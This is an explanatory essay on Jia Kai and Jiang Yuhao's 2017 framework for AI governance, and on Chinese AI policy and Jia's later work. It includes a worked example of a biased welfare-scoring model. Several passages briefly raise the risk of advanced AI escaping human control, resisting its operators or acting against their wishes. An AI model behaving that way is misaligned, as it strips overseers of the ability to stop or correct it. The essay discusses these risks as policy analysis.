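# Jia Kai and Jiang Yuhao's 2017 framework for AI governance: technology, risk and public policy

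## Jia Kai and the Chinese debate on AI policy in 2017

In October 2017 Jia Kai (贾开) and Jiang Yuhao (蒋余浩), two Chinese public policy scholars, published an article on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) in the monthly journal *Chinese Public Administration* (中国行政管理). Its title, 人工智能治理的三个基本问题:技术逻辑、风险挑战与公共政策选择, translates as "Three basic questions of AI governance: technical logic, risk challenges and public policy choices". AI governance here means the laws, policies, standards and institutions that steer how people build and use AI. The article came out about three months after the Chinese government issued its first national plan devoted to AI, when most of the rules the plan called for did not yet exist. It is an early work by Jia, who has continued to write about Chinese AI policy.

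### The authors

Jia came to public policy from engineering. According to the CV on Jia's Shanghai Jiao Tong University staff page, *贾开*, Jia studied electronics at Tsinghua University in Beijing from 2005 to 2009, then took a master's degree at the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Jia returned to Tsinghua for a doctorate at its school of public management from 2012 to 2017. Jia was a Fulbright visiting scholar at the University of California, Davis, in 2015 and 2016, and a visiting scholar at ETLA, an economic research institute in Helsinki, in 2017. The same year, Jia joined the public management school of the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, in Chengdu. The CV lists years but no months, so it is unclear whether Jia wrote the article as a doctoral student or as a new member of staff.

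Jiang's background is closer to law and political theory. According to the author note on The Portobello Bookshop's *Kai Jia*, a bookseller's page for the pair's later book on platform governance in China, Jiang holds a doctorate from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and has published books on critical jurisprudence and deliberative democracy. Jiang was also a postdoctoral fellow at Tsinghua's public management school and a visiting scholar at the European University Institute in Italy. The note lists Jiang as a researcher at the Institute of Public Policy of South China University of Technology, in Guangzhou, but doesn't date that post, so Jiang's affiliation in October 2017 is unconfirmed. The institute's *Research Team* page now includes an analyst who works on data governance and the development of digital industry.

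### Jia's earlier work on new technologies

Before turning to AI, Jia wrote about the internet and Bitcoin. In 2016 Jia published "From Immunity to Regulation: Turning Point of Internet Intermediary Regulatory Agenda" in the *Journal of Law and Technology* at the University of Texas at Austin. Internet intermediaries are companies, such as search engines and video sites, that carry material made by other people, and immunity here means legal protection from liability for that material. Jia also published a Chinese article that year, in 经济社会体制比较 (*Comparative Economic and Social Systems*), on open-source software (code that anyone may read, change and pass on) and open government (letting the public see and use information the state holds). Its subtitle refers to change in government under the influence of the internet.

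More is on record about the reasoning in the Bitcoin chapter that Jia wrote with Falin Zhang for the book *Bitcoin and Beyond* (2017). Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bank behind it. Its users rely on a blockchain, a shared record of payments that many computers keep in parallel, so a government has no obvious institution to license or supervise. The chapter's opening passage divides the literature on technology in general into optimists, who expect technical advances to improve governance, and pessimists, who expect them to damage it. A repository at Florida International University holds this passage under a misspelt name and later date, as Jai (2023), *Prudent enthusiasm and the governance of Bitcoin/blockchain technology*.

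Jia and Zhang took neither side. In their view, a new technology provokes a response from governments, and the two continue to affect each other. They also argued that researchers had largely ignored how China regulated Bitcoin, although China had become the largest Bitcoin market in the world. They called the Chinese approach "prudent enthusiasm", a phrase that appears in their title, "Between liberalization and prohibition: prudent enthusiasm and the governance of Bitcoin/blockchain technology". They offered it as an alternative that both rich and poor countries might consider, while granting that it had problems and an uncertain future. The argument rests on one country and one fast-moving market, which is thin support for a general model. Still, by 2017 Jia was already asking what a government can do with a new technology besides leaving it alone or banning it.

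### AI becomes a national policy

Official interest in AI had grown quickly. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at the board game Go. More than 280 million people in China watched live (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2020, *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence*), and two government insiders later described the match as China's "Sputnik moment". The "Internet Plus" guidelines and the "Made in China 2025" programme had already included AI in 2015, but only as one useful technology among many.

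AlphaGo was a product of machine learning, which means making a program by fitting it to data instead of writing each of its rules by hand. If a bank wants a program to sort loan applications, a programmer could write the rules, such as refusing anyone who has missed two payments or whose debts exceed half of their income. Anyone who reads code can check such a program line by line. With machine learning, the bank starts from a general formula with many adjustable numbers and feeds in the records of thousands of past loans. A procedure then gradually adjusts the numbers until the formula's predictions come close to what the borrowers did. Any rule for refusing people is contained in those numbers, not written down by a person, and depends on which loans were in the records. From 2006 onwards, deep learning, a form of machine learning that passes data through many layers of such numbers, had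 brought large gains in image and speech recognition, and it was the main reason for the new excitement about AI.

In March 2017 Premier Li Keqiang named AI among the emerging industries that the government would foster, as Wang (2017) noted in a China Daily opinion piece, *AI development carries inherent legal risks*. On 20 July the State Council, China's cabinet, released the *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), or New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, addressed to every province and ministry. Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) translated it into English within days, in *Full Translation*.

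Most of the plan concerns research, industry, infrastructure and talent, but one paragraph near the beginning deals with risk. In it, the State Council described AI as a disruptive technology that might change the structure of employment, unsettle legal and social theories, violate personal privacy and strain international relations. It asked for "forward-looking prevention" so that AI would develop in a safe, reliable and controllable way. The plan set its economic and legal targets together, in three steps.

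| By | Core AI industry | Related industries | Law, ethics and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan | first ethical norms, policies and regulations, in some areas |
| 2025 | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan | first system of AI laws, ethical norms and policies; ability to assess and control AI safety |
| 2030 | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan | more complete laws, ethical norms and policies |

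A later chapter of the plan, on supporting measures, gives the details. The State Council wanted research on civil and criminal liability, privacy and property, and information security, as well as a system for tracing responsibility. Self-driving vehicles and service robots were to get safety rules first because they were already in relatively wide use, and the stated purpose was to "lay a legal foundation for the rapid application of new technology". In this passage, law is as much a means of getting products into use as of restraining them. The ethical measures included a code of conduct for designers of AI products and closer study of the products' likely harms and benefits.

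The plan was more ambitious on safety. (The Chinese word 安全 covers both "safety" and "security", and Creemers and colleagues mostly chose "security".) It called for two layers of supervision, one holding designers to account and the other overseeing applications, from the design of an algorithm through product development to use. Officials were to look first at the effect on jobs and, over the longer term, at social ethics. The State Council also called for test methods, a shared test platform and safety certification. These are the beginnings of what Chinese regulators call safety assessment (安全评估), a structured check of an AI service against stated requirements that its provider, a regulator or a third party may carry out. One property to examine was interpretability, the degree to which people can understand why a system produced a given result. This is much harder to achieve for the bank's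 program fitted to data than for its hand-written one. The passage on safety does not specify who would run the tests or what a system would need to do to pass.

Roberts and colleagues argue that the plan is better understood as a "wish list" with strong incentives attached than as a central order. Provincial leaders serve short terms and owe promotion largely to economic results, so they have good reason to take up whatever the central government favours. Tianjin set up a 5 billion dollar fund for AI at about the time the plan appeared. Companies could pick the items that suited them. If that is right, officials had more reason to pursue the economic targets, where they could show progress towards a figure in yuan, than the targets for law and ethics, which had no figures and brought officials little benefit if reached early. The work of interpreting the law and ethics targets fell largely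 to ministries, lawyers and academics.

Political backing for AI grew stronger in October 2017, the month Jia and Jiang's article was published. On 18 October Xi Jinping told the 19th Party Congress that China would promote the integration of AI with the real economy. A month later, Wang cited that speech at the start of a warning about AI's legal risks.

### The journal

*Chinese Public Administration* was a natural place for an academic to address officials. The General Office of the State Council supervises the journal and the Chinese Public Administration Society runs it, according to *助推器 回音壁 摇篮曲*, an essay by 卓越 (Zhuo Yue, 2010) for its twenty-fifth anniversary. Zhuo wrote that the editors chose topics each year to fit the work plans of the government and the society, and that the journal had a duty to explain major state policies. For example, when the central government began merging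 ministries in 2008, the journal ran a series of articles to help local governments understand the reform.

Zhuo, a professor at Xiamen University, had published in the journal almost every year and wrote the essay as a tribute, so its praise should be discounted somewhat. The essay is more concrete about the journal's readership. From 2001 the journal had a section for the new professional degree in public administration. In 2004 it co-hosted a conference in Xiamen on measuring government performance, which drew officials from more than 20 central bodies and local governments and academics from more than 50 universities and research institutes. An article in the journal could reach people who drafted rules and people who taught future officials.

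Digital technology was already a familiar subject in the journal. The October 2015 issue, whose contents are listed in Oriprobe's *Chinese Public Administration* (2015), had an article by Gao Xiaoping of the society on how big data was changing governance, followed by one by Zhang Shucun of the Shandong Academy of Social Sciences on a big-data platform for administration. In both titles, data is something government can use.

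### Two meanings of AI governance

That use of technology by the state is one reason the Chinese phrase for AI governance, 人工智能治理, can confuse foreign readers. It can mean either governing AI or governing with AI. 张, 曾 and 刘 (2023), in *中国式治理现代化视域下的人工智能治理*, combine both meanings. They define AI governance as a process in which government, business and society jointly promote the development and use of AI, through formal and informal arrangements, and also use AI to improve human welfare. They regard it as part of modernising the state.

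The July 2017 plan has both strands too. It includes measures on liability and safety, but also "smart courts", which would use AI to collect evidence and analyse cases, and systems to detect shifts in public mood early and help maintain social stability. A person can favour one kind of AI governance and doubt the other, so it matters which one an author means. In Jia's CV, Shanghai Jiao Tong University groups the Chinese articles by field. It lists the 2017 article under "digital public governance", which includes the governance of AI and blockchain, and the 2016 article on open government under "digital government". The grouping dates from years later, but it suggests that Jia counts the AI article as work on governing the technology.

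The same narrower meaning appears in another article of October 2017, Chen Weiguang's *关于人工智能治理问题的若干思考* ("Some thoughts on the issue of artificial intelligence governance"), in the journal 学术前沿 (*Academic Frontiers*). Chen, a professor of finance at Guangdong University of Foreign Studies who specialised in global economic governance, defined AI governance as the coordination, handling, supervision and standardisation of problems such as public safety and ethics, from research through to application. Like the State Council, Chen called AI a "disruptive technology". Chen argued that China therefore had to assess the harmful effects thoroughly in advance and build governance at several levels, including by helping to write international rules. Chen did not oppose the national AI strategy, which the article's abstract presents as a response to competition between the major powers.

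Chen's notes show some of what a Chinese scholar could draw on that autumn. They cite a study of AI regulation by the American lawyer Matthew Scherer, which had appeared in Chinese translation only that May, a commentary on the United States government's AI report, a piece from Alibaba's research institute on whether AI might overturn existing legal systems, and a 2016 article on how government should adapt to AI. One note quotes the computer scientist Pei Wang on systems that learn. Wang wrote that designers can give these systems certain beliefs and motives at the start, but that these will not fully determine what the systems do, because experience shapes them too. This is a problem for regulators, because an inspector can approve the design of the bank's loan program without seeing what the program learned from the loans.

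## The 2017 article and its three questions

The title of Jia and Jiang's article, as Shanghai Jiao Tong University lists it, names three questions: the technical logic of AI, the risks and challenges it brings, and the choices open to public policy. Neither the text nor an abstract was available, so it is unclear how Jia and Jiang defined AI, which risks they named, what they recommended, or whether they discussed a loss of human control over AI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The three questions can still be applied to a case. The example below does not come from Jia and Jiang, and the other scholars it mentions were not writing about the 2017 article.

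A welfare office has 1,000 past decisions on applications for a cash benefit, 500 from a northern district and 500 from a southern one. Applicants in the two districts were equally needy, but caseworkers approved 60% in the north and 30% in the south. Perhaps managers in the south were trying to save money, or read the rules more strictly. The office wants quicker and more consistent decisions, so it trains a model on these records to predict whether a caseworker would approve an application.

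### Technical logic: how the model learns the gap

The two districts' approval rates differ by 30 percentage points, which is too large a gap to be an accident of who applied. With 500 decisions in each district, chance alone would typically move the difference by about 3 points, so a training procedure will fit it as a real pattern.

Suppose the records show each applicant's district, income, rent and household size, and that everything except the district looks the same in north and south. For each applicant, the model estimates the chance of approval, *p*. A standard training procedure adds a penalty for each past decision, which is small if the model gave a high chance to what the caseworker did and large if it gave a low one. The northern district had 300 approvals and 200 refusals, so its total penalty is −300 ln *p* − 200 ln(1 − *p*). This is smallest where 300/*p* = 200/(1 − *p*),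 which gives *p* = 0.6. The same calculation for the south gives 0.3. The model has learned the two approval rates exactly, although no programmer wrote a rule about districts.

The gap grows much wider when the office turns these numbers into decisions. If it approves everyone with an estimated chance above 50%, it approves all 500 northern applicants and none of the southern ones. If it has money for 450 grants and gives them to the applicants with the highest scores, all 450 go to the north. The gap was 30 points in the old decisions, and it is now 100 points in the first case and 90 in the second.

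A routine accuracy test would not reveal the problem. With the 50% cut-off, the model's decisions match the caseworkers' in 650 of the 1,000 cases, made up of the 300 northern approvals and the 350 southern refusals. A model that did not use the district would give everyone a 45% chance, refuse them all and match the caseworkers' decisions in only 550 cases. The model that treats the districts differently scores higher because the test measures agreement with the decisions that contained the gap.

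Deleting the district from the records would not necessarily close the gap. Suppose the records also show which of two branches received each application, and that 90% of northern applicants used the branch by the river while 90% of southern applicants used the one by the station. The river branch then handled 450 northern and 50 southern applications, of which caseworkers approved 270 and 15, or 57% overall. At the station branch, they approved 33%. A model trained without the district still learns this 24-point gap between the branches, and the cut-off widens it again.

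| | Northern applicants approved | Southern applicants approved |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 60% | 30% |
| Model that uses the district | 100% | 0% |
| Model that uses the branch instead | 90% | 10% |

In *Before Ethical Thoughts*, Xu, a philosopher at Wuhan University, argues that machine learning has inherent technical defects, including dependence on data, bias and the black box (a system whose outputs people can see but whose reasons they cannot readily inspect). Xu argues that some ethical risks follow inevitably from these defects, not from anyone's neglect of ethics. Xu therefore thinks that starting with moral criticism of the technology is too harsh and leads to unrealistic advice.

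The welfare model supports about half of this. Nobody at the office needed to be prejudiced against the south for the gap to appear, and any competent training procedure would have found the pattern. But the office chose to have the model predict a caseworker's likely decision. It could instead have had a panel reassess the files under one set of rules and trained the model on the panel's findings. The gap became inevitable only after the office made that choice, so it is fair to hold the office responsible.

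### Risks: who is harmed

Southern applicants bear most of the harm. Caseworkers used to approve 150 of them, and the model with the 50% cut-off approves none. The office doesn't save money either, because it now pays for 500 grants in the north, compared with the 450 that caseworkers approved across both districts.

Some northern applicants may have a grievance too. Equal need doesn't show how many people met the legal conditions for the benefit. If all 1,000 did, caseworkers wrongly refused 200 people in the north as well as 350 in the south, and the northern approval rate was never a proper standard. If only 30% did, the southern approval rate was right and the north was paying out too much. The records don't show how many people qualified, because they contain only the caseworkers' decisions.

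The harm is also hard for applicants to notice. A woman in the south who receives a refusal sees only her own letter, which may well give a neutral-sounding reason, such as a low score. To notice the harm, she would have to compare her case with those of northern applicants in similar circumstances, and only the office holds those files.

Over time the model can also distort the evidence against it. Suppose that 1,000 more people apply the next year, divided as before, and that staff follow the model every time. The office then retrains the model on both years' records, which now show 800 approvals out of 1,000 in the north (80%) and 150 out of 1,000 in the south (15%). The gap has grown from 30 points to 65, although nothing about the applicants has changed. Gu Xin and Guo Fenglin (2025), in *算法偏误的公共治理* ("Public governance of algorithmic bias"), include feedback loops of this general kind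 among the causes of biased decisions, along with the algorithms' own logic and the limits of human reasoning. The results they describe include poor representation of some social groups, higher error rates in recognising them, and policies misapplied to them.

Other risks depend less on how the model works. *算法行政* ("Algorithmic administration"), a review by Liu Te, Zheng Yueping and Cao Mengbing (2024) of research on algorithms in public administration, lists opacity, dependence on technology, democratic accountability, bias and discrimination, and the ability of institutions to adapt. Bias in the welfare office comes directly from fitting a model to unequal decisions, but dependence on technology can arise without machine learning. An office that bought an ordinary hand-written program and then dismissed the staff who knew the benefit rules would be just as dependent on its supplier.

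The welfare model is biased without being opaque, though people often treat opacity as the source of bias. In its simplest form, the model has one number for the district, and anyone who opens the file can see that living in the north multiplies the odds of approval by 3.5. In a large model with millions of such numbers, the bias would be harder to find, but the opacity would not have caused it. If a government required every model to be explainable, the inspector's work would be easier, but the southern applicants would be no better off unless somebody acted on the explanation.

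### Policy choices: what a regulator could require

Some measures that sound sensible would do very little here. Publishing the program's code would reveal only a standard training procedure, which would be the same if the program had learned from fair decisions. Deleting the district would fail for the reason already given. A right of appeal would help only the people who use it. If 50 of the 500 refused southern applicants appealed and half of them won, 475 would still be refused.

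A more useful requirement is to report approval rates by district before the model goes into service. The office then has to keep the district on file, even if the model never receives it as an input. This is in some tension with privacy rules, since the usual advice is to hold as little personal data as possible, but an auditor cannot measure a gap between groups without knowing who belongs to which. The sample also has to be large enough, because with 20 decisions from each district, chance alone would typically move the difference by about 15 points, and an auditor could easily mistake a real gap of 30 points for chance. With 500 decisions from each, there would be little doubt that a gap of that size was real.

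The regulator could also ask for paired tests, in which the office takes a real application, changes only the district or the branch, and runs it through the model again. If the answer changes, the model is using something that should not matter. The test takes little effort and needs no access to the model's inner workings. But it only detects features that the tester thinks to change, and a tester who changed the district but not the branch would pass the second model in the table.

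Neither test shows the right approval rate. To find it, the regulator would have to order a review of the old files. Caseworkers from outside both districts could take 100 files from each, with the district and branch removed, and decide them under one written set of rules. If they approve about half of the files from each district, the office knows that the north was somewhat generous and the south much too strict, and it can relabel more of the records and retrain the model. This is slow and costs money, which is presumably why an office that wanted quicker decisions would not volunteer for it. An order to equalise the two rates would be faster, but the office could comply by refusing more people in the north.

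After launch, the regulator could require monthly figures by district and human review of every refusal, and ban retraining the model on its own decisions. The ban is important because the gap grew so quickly in the example. Human review is less effective if reviewers have 200 files a day and see the model's score before they begin.

China's existing rules on safety assessment would fit this case only in part. In February 2024 a national standards committee published basic safety requirements for generative AI services, meaning services that produce text, images or other content. The requirements cover training data, the model and the provider's safety measures. Jia's policy brief for a Tsinghua University research centre, *厘清算法安全(影响)评估制度逻辑* ("Clarifying the institutional logic of algorithm safety and impact assessment"), notes that the document isn't binding and that its effect depends on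 how regulators, developers and outside assessors use it. The requirements wouldn't cover a model that scores benefit claims, because it produces no such content. An assessment of that model could still be divided into the same three parts, provided that the data check included a comparison between districts, since a check for illegal or low-quality material would find nothing wrong with the office's 1,000 records.

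Gu and Guo also consider who should act. They found that government, companies and society had all made some effort against algorithmic bias, but with limited breadth, depth and staying power. They want the state to rely less on administrative orders alone and to coordinate the work of the other two, a role they call metagovernance. This is plausible for a shopping site, which has a reason to care because customers who feel cheated can leave. Welfare applicants have nowhere else to go, so there is less pressure of this kind. Other cities could still put market pressure on the firm that sold the model by refusing to buy it, but most of the burden would fall on a regulator independent of the welfare office and on local groups that can collect and compare refusal letters.

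### Whether a framework from 2017 goes out of date

The welfare model, which takes in a form and returns a number, is the kind of system a policy scholar in 2017 could easily have had in mind. The weakness of a framework that begins from how AI works is that AI may soon work differently, and the risks and policies derived from the old account may then be wrong or incomplete.

If the office replaced its model with a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text, which read the whole application and drafted the decision letter, the technical account would change a good deal. An inspector could no longer look up a single number for the district. Any bias might come from the office's 1,000 decisions or from the text on which a company trained the system years earlier. The answer may also vary with how fluently the applicant writes, so people in both districts who write less fluently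 could also lose out.

The policies are less outdated than the technical account. Approval rates by district still reveal a gap, and so do paired tests, although the tester would now also have to vary the wording and run each application several times. These measures still work because they rely on what goes into a system and what comes out. A rule that required the office to publish the weight it gives to each item on the form would no longer work, because it assumes a particular design. A legislator who expects the technology to change therefore has some reason to prefer rules about results, even though rules about design are easier to check in advance.

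The framework is harder to apply to dangers that have not yet appeared. Pekingnology, a newsletter on China, remarked that the most serious ones may still lie ahead when it introduced an interview with Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who has written on AI risk with Jia. Loss of human control could be one of them. The welfare office's first model gives no reason for this worry, since it only returns a number when a clerk enters a form. The worry makes sense only for systems that pursue a task over many steps, use other software and might act against their operators' wishes. Anyone using the three questions would first need to include such systems in the technical account. The policy answers would then differ too, and might include limits on what a system may do without permission and a reliable way of stopping it.

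So the three questions can outlast the answers given in 2017, but this is a rather weak defence of them. Almost any technology raises the questions of how it works, what could go wrong and what government should do, and headings this broad cannot go out of date because they make no specific claims. Their value depends on whether the user connects the answers, so that a change in the technical account leads to a second look at the risks and the rules. Jia and Jiang had a new technology to consider by 2025, when the *IPP Quarterly* (2025), a journal of the South China University of Technology, published their article with two colleagues on what China should do after the breakthrough of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of large language models.

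### Gasser and Almeida's layered model

The legal scholar Urs Gasser and the computer scientist Virgilio Almeida published another three-part scheme in 2017, *A Layered Model for AI Governance*. They too started from the technical difficulty that AI systems are black boxes and that developers know far more about them than consumers or policymakers do. They arranged the means of governance in layers. The bottom layer is technical and covers standards and the governance of data and algorithms. Above it are an ethical layer of principles and then a social and legal layer of norms, regulation and legislation. They expected standards and principles to come early, and laws for particular uses to follow as those uses matured.

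In the welfare office, the technical layer would include the comparison of approval rates, the ethical layer would include the principle that equally needy people deserve equal treatment, and the legal layer would include the right of appeal. The layered model is useful for showing that these measures depend on each other. For example, an appeal tribunal can do little about unequal treatment if no standard requires the office to keep figures by district.

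However, Gasser and Almeida's layers are all parts of the response, and none of them is risk. A regulator who began with their scheme could place each measure in a layer but would still need to work out what was going wrong in the southern district, and why. Jia and Jiang's framework gives that inquiry its own heading, between technology and policy. But it doesn't include an order for introducing the measures, and the order matters to an office whose model is already refusing people while the legislature debates a law.

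## How Jia Kai's own work developed from 2018 to 2026

The 2017 framework left open the order in which a government should act, and Jia returned to that problem several times. Jia's later work still covered technology, risk and policy, but did not always start with technology.

### From AI to algorithms

In June 2018 Jia, Guo Yuhui and Lei Hongzhu published an international comparison of public policies on AI in the journal 电子政务 (*E-Government*). Jia's CV at Shanghai Jiao Tong University also lists a state-funded project from 2018 to 2021 on how government should change its own methods as AI develops, which is closer to governing with AI than to governing it.

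In January 2019 Jia published again in *Chinese Public Administration*, with an article on AI and algorithm governance (算法治理), meaning rules and institutions aimed at algorithms and their effects. Algorithms are a narrower target for regulation than AI, since a regulator can inspect a welfare office's scoring model but not a whole field of technology. The category is also broader in one way, because rules about algorithms can cover hand-written programs without machine learning.

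In *算法全球治理* ("Global governance of algorithms"), Jia, Zhao Jing and Zhou Kedi (2022) listed the risks of algorithms and cited the 2019 article for four of them: discrimination, black boxes, polarisation and forgery. Discrimination and black boxes could arise in the welfare office. Polarisation is more a problem with systems that choose what people read, and forgery with systems that make convincing false images or text.

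### Soft governance in 2021

In the roughly five years to 2021, governments, companies and other bodies issued more than 160 sets of AI ethics guidelines. Most were a form of soft governance, which relies on principles, guidelines and voluntary standards instead of binding law. Jia and Xue Lan compared such efforts around the world in a 2021 article in 公共管理评论, a public management journal. They gave three reasons why AI's ethical problems and safety risks called for soft governance: AI challenges human agency, code acts as a set of rules, and AI systems are black boxes.

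All three are difficult for ordinary law, which generally expects a person to have made a decision, under a rule others can read, for reasons a court can examine. Jia and Zhang (2021) explained the second reason, the least familiar, more fully in *Categorization and eccentricity of AI risks*. (This is Nan Zhang of Tsinghua, not the co-author of the Bitcoin chapter.) They began with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can put into words. Programmers could once automate only what people could spell out, so much of life stayed outside software. Machine learning removes that limit, so code can regulate far more of what people do.

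These are good reasons to think existing law has gaps, but weaker reasons to fill them with voluntary principles. If nobody can see why a model refused an applicant, a company's promise to be fair is as hard to check as a legal duty, and there is no penalty for breaking the promise.

Jia and Xue criticised the soft approach as well as explaining it, and Jia and Zhang collected other researchers' objections. Some researchers suspected companies of backing guidelines to avoid real regulation, or to present a social problem as a technical one. Others had run a controlled experiment in which ethical guidelines failed to change what technology professionals did. The drafters also came from a narrow group, mostly technical experts and men. Jia and Zhang noted in favour of guidelines that they are quick to write and easy to change, and that governments feared binding rules might hold back a young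 technology.

China produced its own example in January 2021, when the national committee for information security standards issued a voluntary guide to preventing ethical and safety risks from AI. The guide was for people who develop, make, deploy or use AI. The committee named five kinds of risk: loss of control, harm to society, infringement of people's rights, discrimination, and unclear responsibility. Loss of control meant behaviour or effects beyond what the people behind a system had planned, understood or could manage. That could describe a very advanced system that resists its operators or a fairly simple one that its makers tested badly.

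### Measuring the guidelines against the risks

Jia and Zhang wanted to know whether these guidelines addressed the right risks. They coded 123 guidelines, containing 1,023 articles, from the collection kept by AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit organisation. To judge the contents, they needed a list of risks that did not come from the guidelines.

They built this list from the standard division of risk into probability and severity, and split each in two. Probability depends on how well people understand the setting and on whether the harm breaks a stated rule. Severity depends on how many people suffer and for how long. They chose this over the usual technology-based method, which follows an AI system from collecting data to putting the product into use and asks what could go wrong at each stage. They thought that method useful for a manager but too narrow, because it leaves out the society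 in which people use the system.

| Pair | First type | Second type |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Specific: a credit-scoring program discriminates | General: advanced AI rebels |
| Kind of harm | Legal: a system violates a stated right | Ethical: a system sways public opinion |
| People affected | Individual: loss of privacy | Collective: algorithmic bias |
| Duration | Generational: harm from current technology | Transgenerational: harm from far more advanced AI |

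The welfare model from the earlier example would count as specific, collective and generational. It would also count as legal if the law forbids treating the two districts unequally.

Jia and Zhang found the guidelines "eccentric", meaning off-centre, because the drafters had largely underestimated collective and generational risks. They define collective risks as harms that fall on groups and generational risks as harms from the technology of the day. The finding about groups is plausible, since a guideline built around individual consent and privacy would do little for southern applicants who never learn how the north was treated.

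However, "underestimated" is a strong word for a finding based on a count of articles. The four pairs sort risks into types but do not weight them. Coding can show that guidelines seldom mention a type of harm, but deciding that they should mention it more requires a separate judgement of how likely and how severe it is.

This is also an early appearance in Jia's work of frontier risk, meaning severe danger from the most advanced AI systems. Jia and Zhang included it in the table but described general risks as mainly reflecting people's "imaginative concern". They criticised drafters for neglecting nearer problems, without denying that advanced AI could harm future generations.

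### Algorithms that cross borders

The 2022 article with Zhao and Zhou came out of a commercial problem. Companies were training models on one country's data and using them in another without knowing which rules applied. The article's example is self-driving cars. A driving model's accuracy depends on how complete its road tests are across different countries, but governments often restrict the export of road-test data because it can bear on national security. A carmaker could get around these restrictions by training a model in each country, then exporting the models and combining them.

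The paper pointed out that a model can give away information about its training data even if the recordings stay at home. In a model inversion attack, someone reconstructs personal data from the model, with varying accuracy. In a membership inference attack, someone works out whether a particular person's record was in the training set. The attacker often needs only to send the model queries and read the answers. A ban on exporting data is therefore incomplete if models can be exported freely, but a ban on exporting models would stop the carmaker from combining its tests.

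Jia and the two co-authors moved away from the first of the 2017 questions here. They chose not to start from the technical logic of algorithms because computer scientists have no general definition of an algorithm. Instead, they sorted the issues by how closely an algorithm is tied to data and by whether it affects the interests of private parties, a group such as a nation, or the world. For example, a search engine's ranking has a moderate tie to data and affects mainly private interests. Export controls on core technology have a weak tie and affect national interests. Open-source software also has a weak tie, but its benefits are global.

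The more closely an algorithm is tied to data, the more a government should apply its data rules. Where the tie is weak, it should treat the algorithm as a technology, product or service. This would save governments from inventing a new regime for every algorithm. However, the driving model is hard to classify because it fits two of the paper's categories. It contains patterns extracted from road tests, which counts as a strong tie, but it also takes in fresh data and works out an answer, which counts as a moderate one. The approach also still depends on technical logic, since an official would have to know how the model works to classify it.

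The article is more definite than the 2017 framework about the order in which to address issues. The authors wanted China to build on existing agreements about data flows, starting with issues on which countries broadly agree, such as open databases, and leaving national security for later. They gave encryption as a precedent. The United States strictly controlled encryption exports after the Second World War but relaxed the controls towards the end of the century, partly because open-source software had made them hard to enforce.

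They also expected the sorting to change with the technology, so they turned to agile governance (敏捷治理), in which regulators adopt early, adjustable measures and revise them as evidence comes in. They cited a 2019 article by Xue and Zhao on the idea, so Jia did not originate it. Jia applied it to algorithms, including in a 2023 article with colleagues on the theory of agile algorithm governance.

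### Safety assessment as a way of learning

Agile governance needs a source of evidence, and Jia looked for one in safety assessment. In 2022 and 2023 Jia led a project on assessing the effects of algorithms for a Tsinghua research centre, which later published Jia's 2024 policy brief. New rules were the immediate prompt for the brief. From August 2023, providers of generative AI services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people had to carry out a safety assessment. In February 2024 the standards committee that had issued the 2021 guide, by then renamed, published basic safety requirements that spelled out what to assess. Jia wrote that this was the first time a national body had set out what such an assessment should cover for AI algorithms.

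In Jia's account, ordinary regulation deals with harmful results, while an assessment examines how a company builds and uses a system. The assessment is meant to leave a record that regulators and companies can learn from, and to give the company a reason to change the system early. Jia thought this suited algorithms because their risks depend on where people use them, their workings are hard to explain, and their failures are a matter of probability rather than of single cases.

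Jia compared three ways to design an assessment.

- Environmental impact assessment brings in the public and requires a comparison with alternatives. It is slow, and full disclosure may expose trade secrets.
- Data protection assessment, as in European law, relies on cooperation between company and regulator and does not require publication. The regulator may end up serving the company.
- Canada's checklist for automated government decisions has more than 80 questions and sorts systems into four levels of risk. It is clear, but may miss whatever its authors did not think to ask.

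Jia placed the Chinese requirements closest to the Canadian list. This fits a little awkwardly with Jia's case for assessment, which rests on how much remains unknown. Jia answered that companies left entirely to assess themselves might learn nothing useful, and that a fixed list at least gets the process going, provided that regulators treat it as a starting point and keep revising it. This is reasonable, but Jia did not say what should happen when a service fails an item, and until a regulator decides that, a company can complete the form and carry on as before.

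The brief concerns services already on offer, and loss of human control plays no part in it.

### Against the nuclear analogy

Frontier risk became prominent in Jia's work in 2025, after governments held international meetings on AI in Britain, China and France. Su Ruolin and Jia (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy"), responded to people who wanted to control AI much as governments control nuclear technology. They named the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who favoured restricting the spread of the most capable systems, and the UN secretary-general António Guterres, who had called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

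Su and Jia objected that the analogy obscures AI's "technical logic, risk logic and control logic". These are nearly the same as the three questions in the 2017 framework, and in the same order, but here the answers depend on each other.

The technical difference is that nuclear technology came out of secret, closely controlled laboratories and has limited uses, while AI has grown largely through open-source work and its value depends on people trying it in many settings. In this respect they thought AI was more like solar power.

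This makes the risks different. A nuclear regulator knows what the danger is but may not know who has the material, whereas Su and Jia argued that neither regulators nor companies can say in advance what will go wrong with AI, or where. They called this "common ignorance" (共同无知), citing Jia's 2023 article on agile governance for the term. The difference in risk also affects policy. Nuclear control can rest on a central authority that watches uranium, plutonium and large facilities. For AI, they preferred many overlapping arrangements, including agile governance and experimentalist governance, in which different authorities try different methods towards a shared goal and compare the results.

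They also rejected comparing the United States and China today to the two sides of the Cold War, because the two countries' economies depend heavily on each other. They feared that talk of a race would make cooperation harder and an arms race more likely. They added that some politicians choose the analogy because it supports a policy they already want.

The paper is persuasive against copying the nuclear treaties wholesale, but less so against strict control of a few very capable systems. Su and Jia themselves observed that large language models had made computing power scarce, which gives governments something physical to monitor, though less easily than uranium. They cited DeepSeek as evidence that American export controls do not work, but one company's success does not show how much further it would have gone with unrestricted chips.

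Agile governance works by correcting mistakes, so it suits errors that people can undo. But once a developer has published a model's weights, the adjustable numbers that make it work, nobody can recall every copy. Common ignorance about what a more capable model might make possible is therefore a reason for care before publication as well as flexibility afterwards. Su and Jia thought controls introduced too early could do harm, including by slowing innovation and widening the gap between countries with AI and those without, but they gave much less attention to the harm from controls introduced too late.

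### Jia and Jiang on DeepSeek

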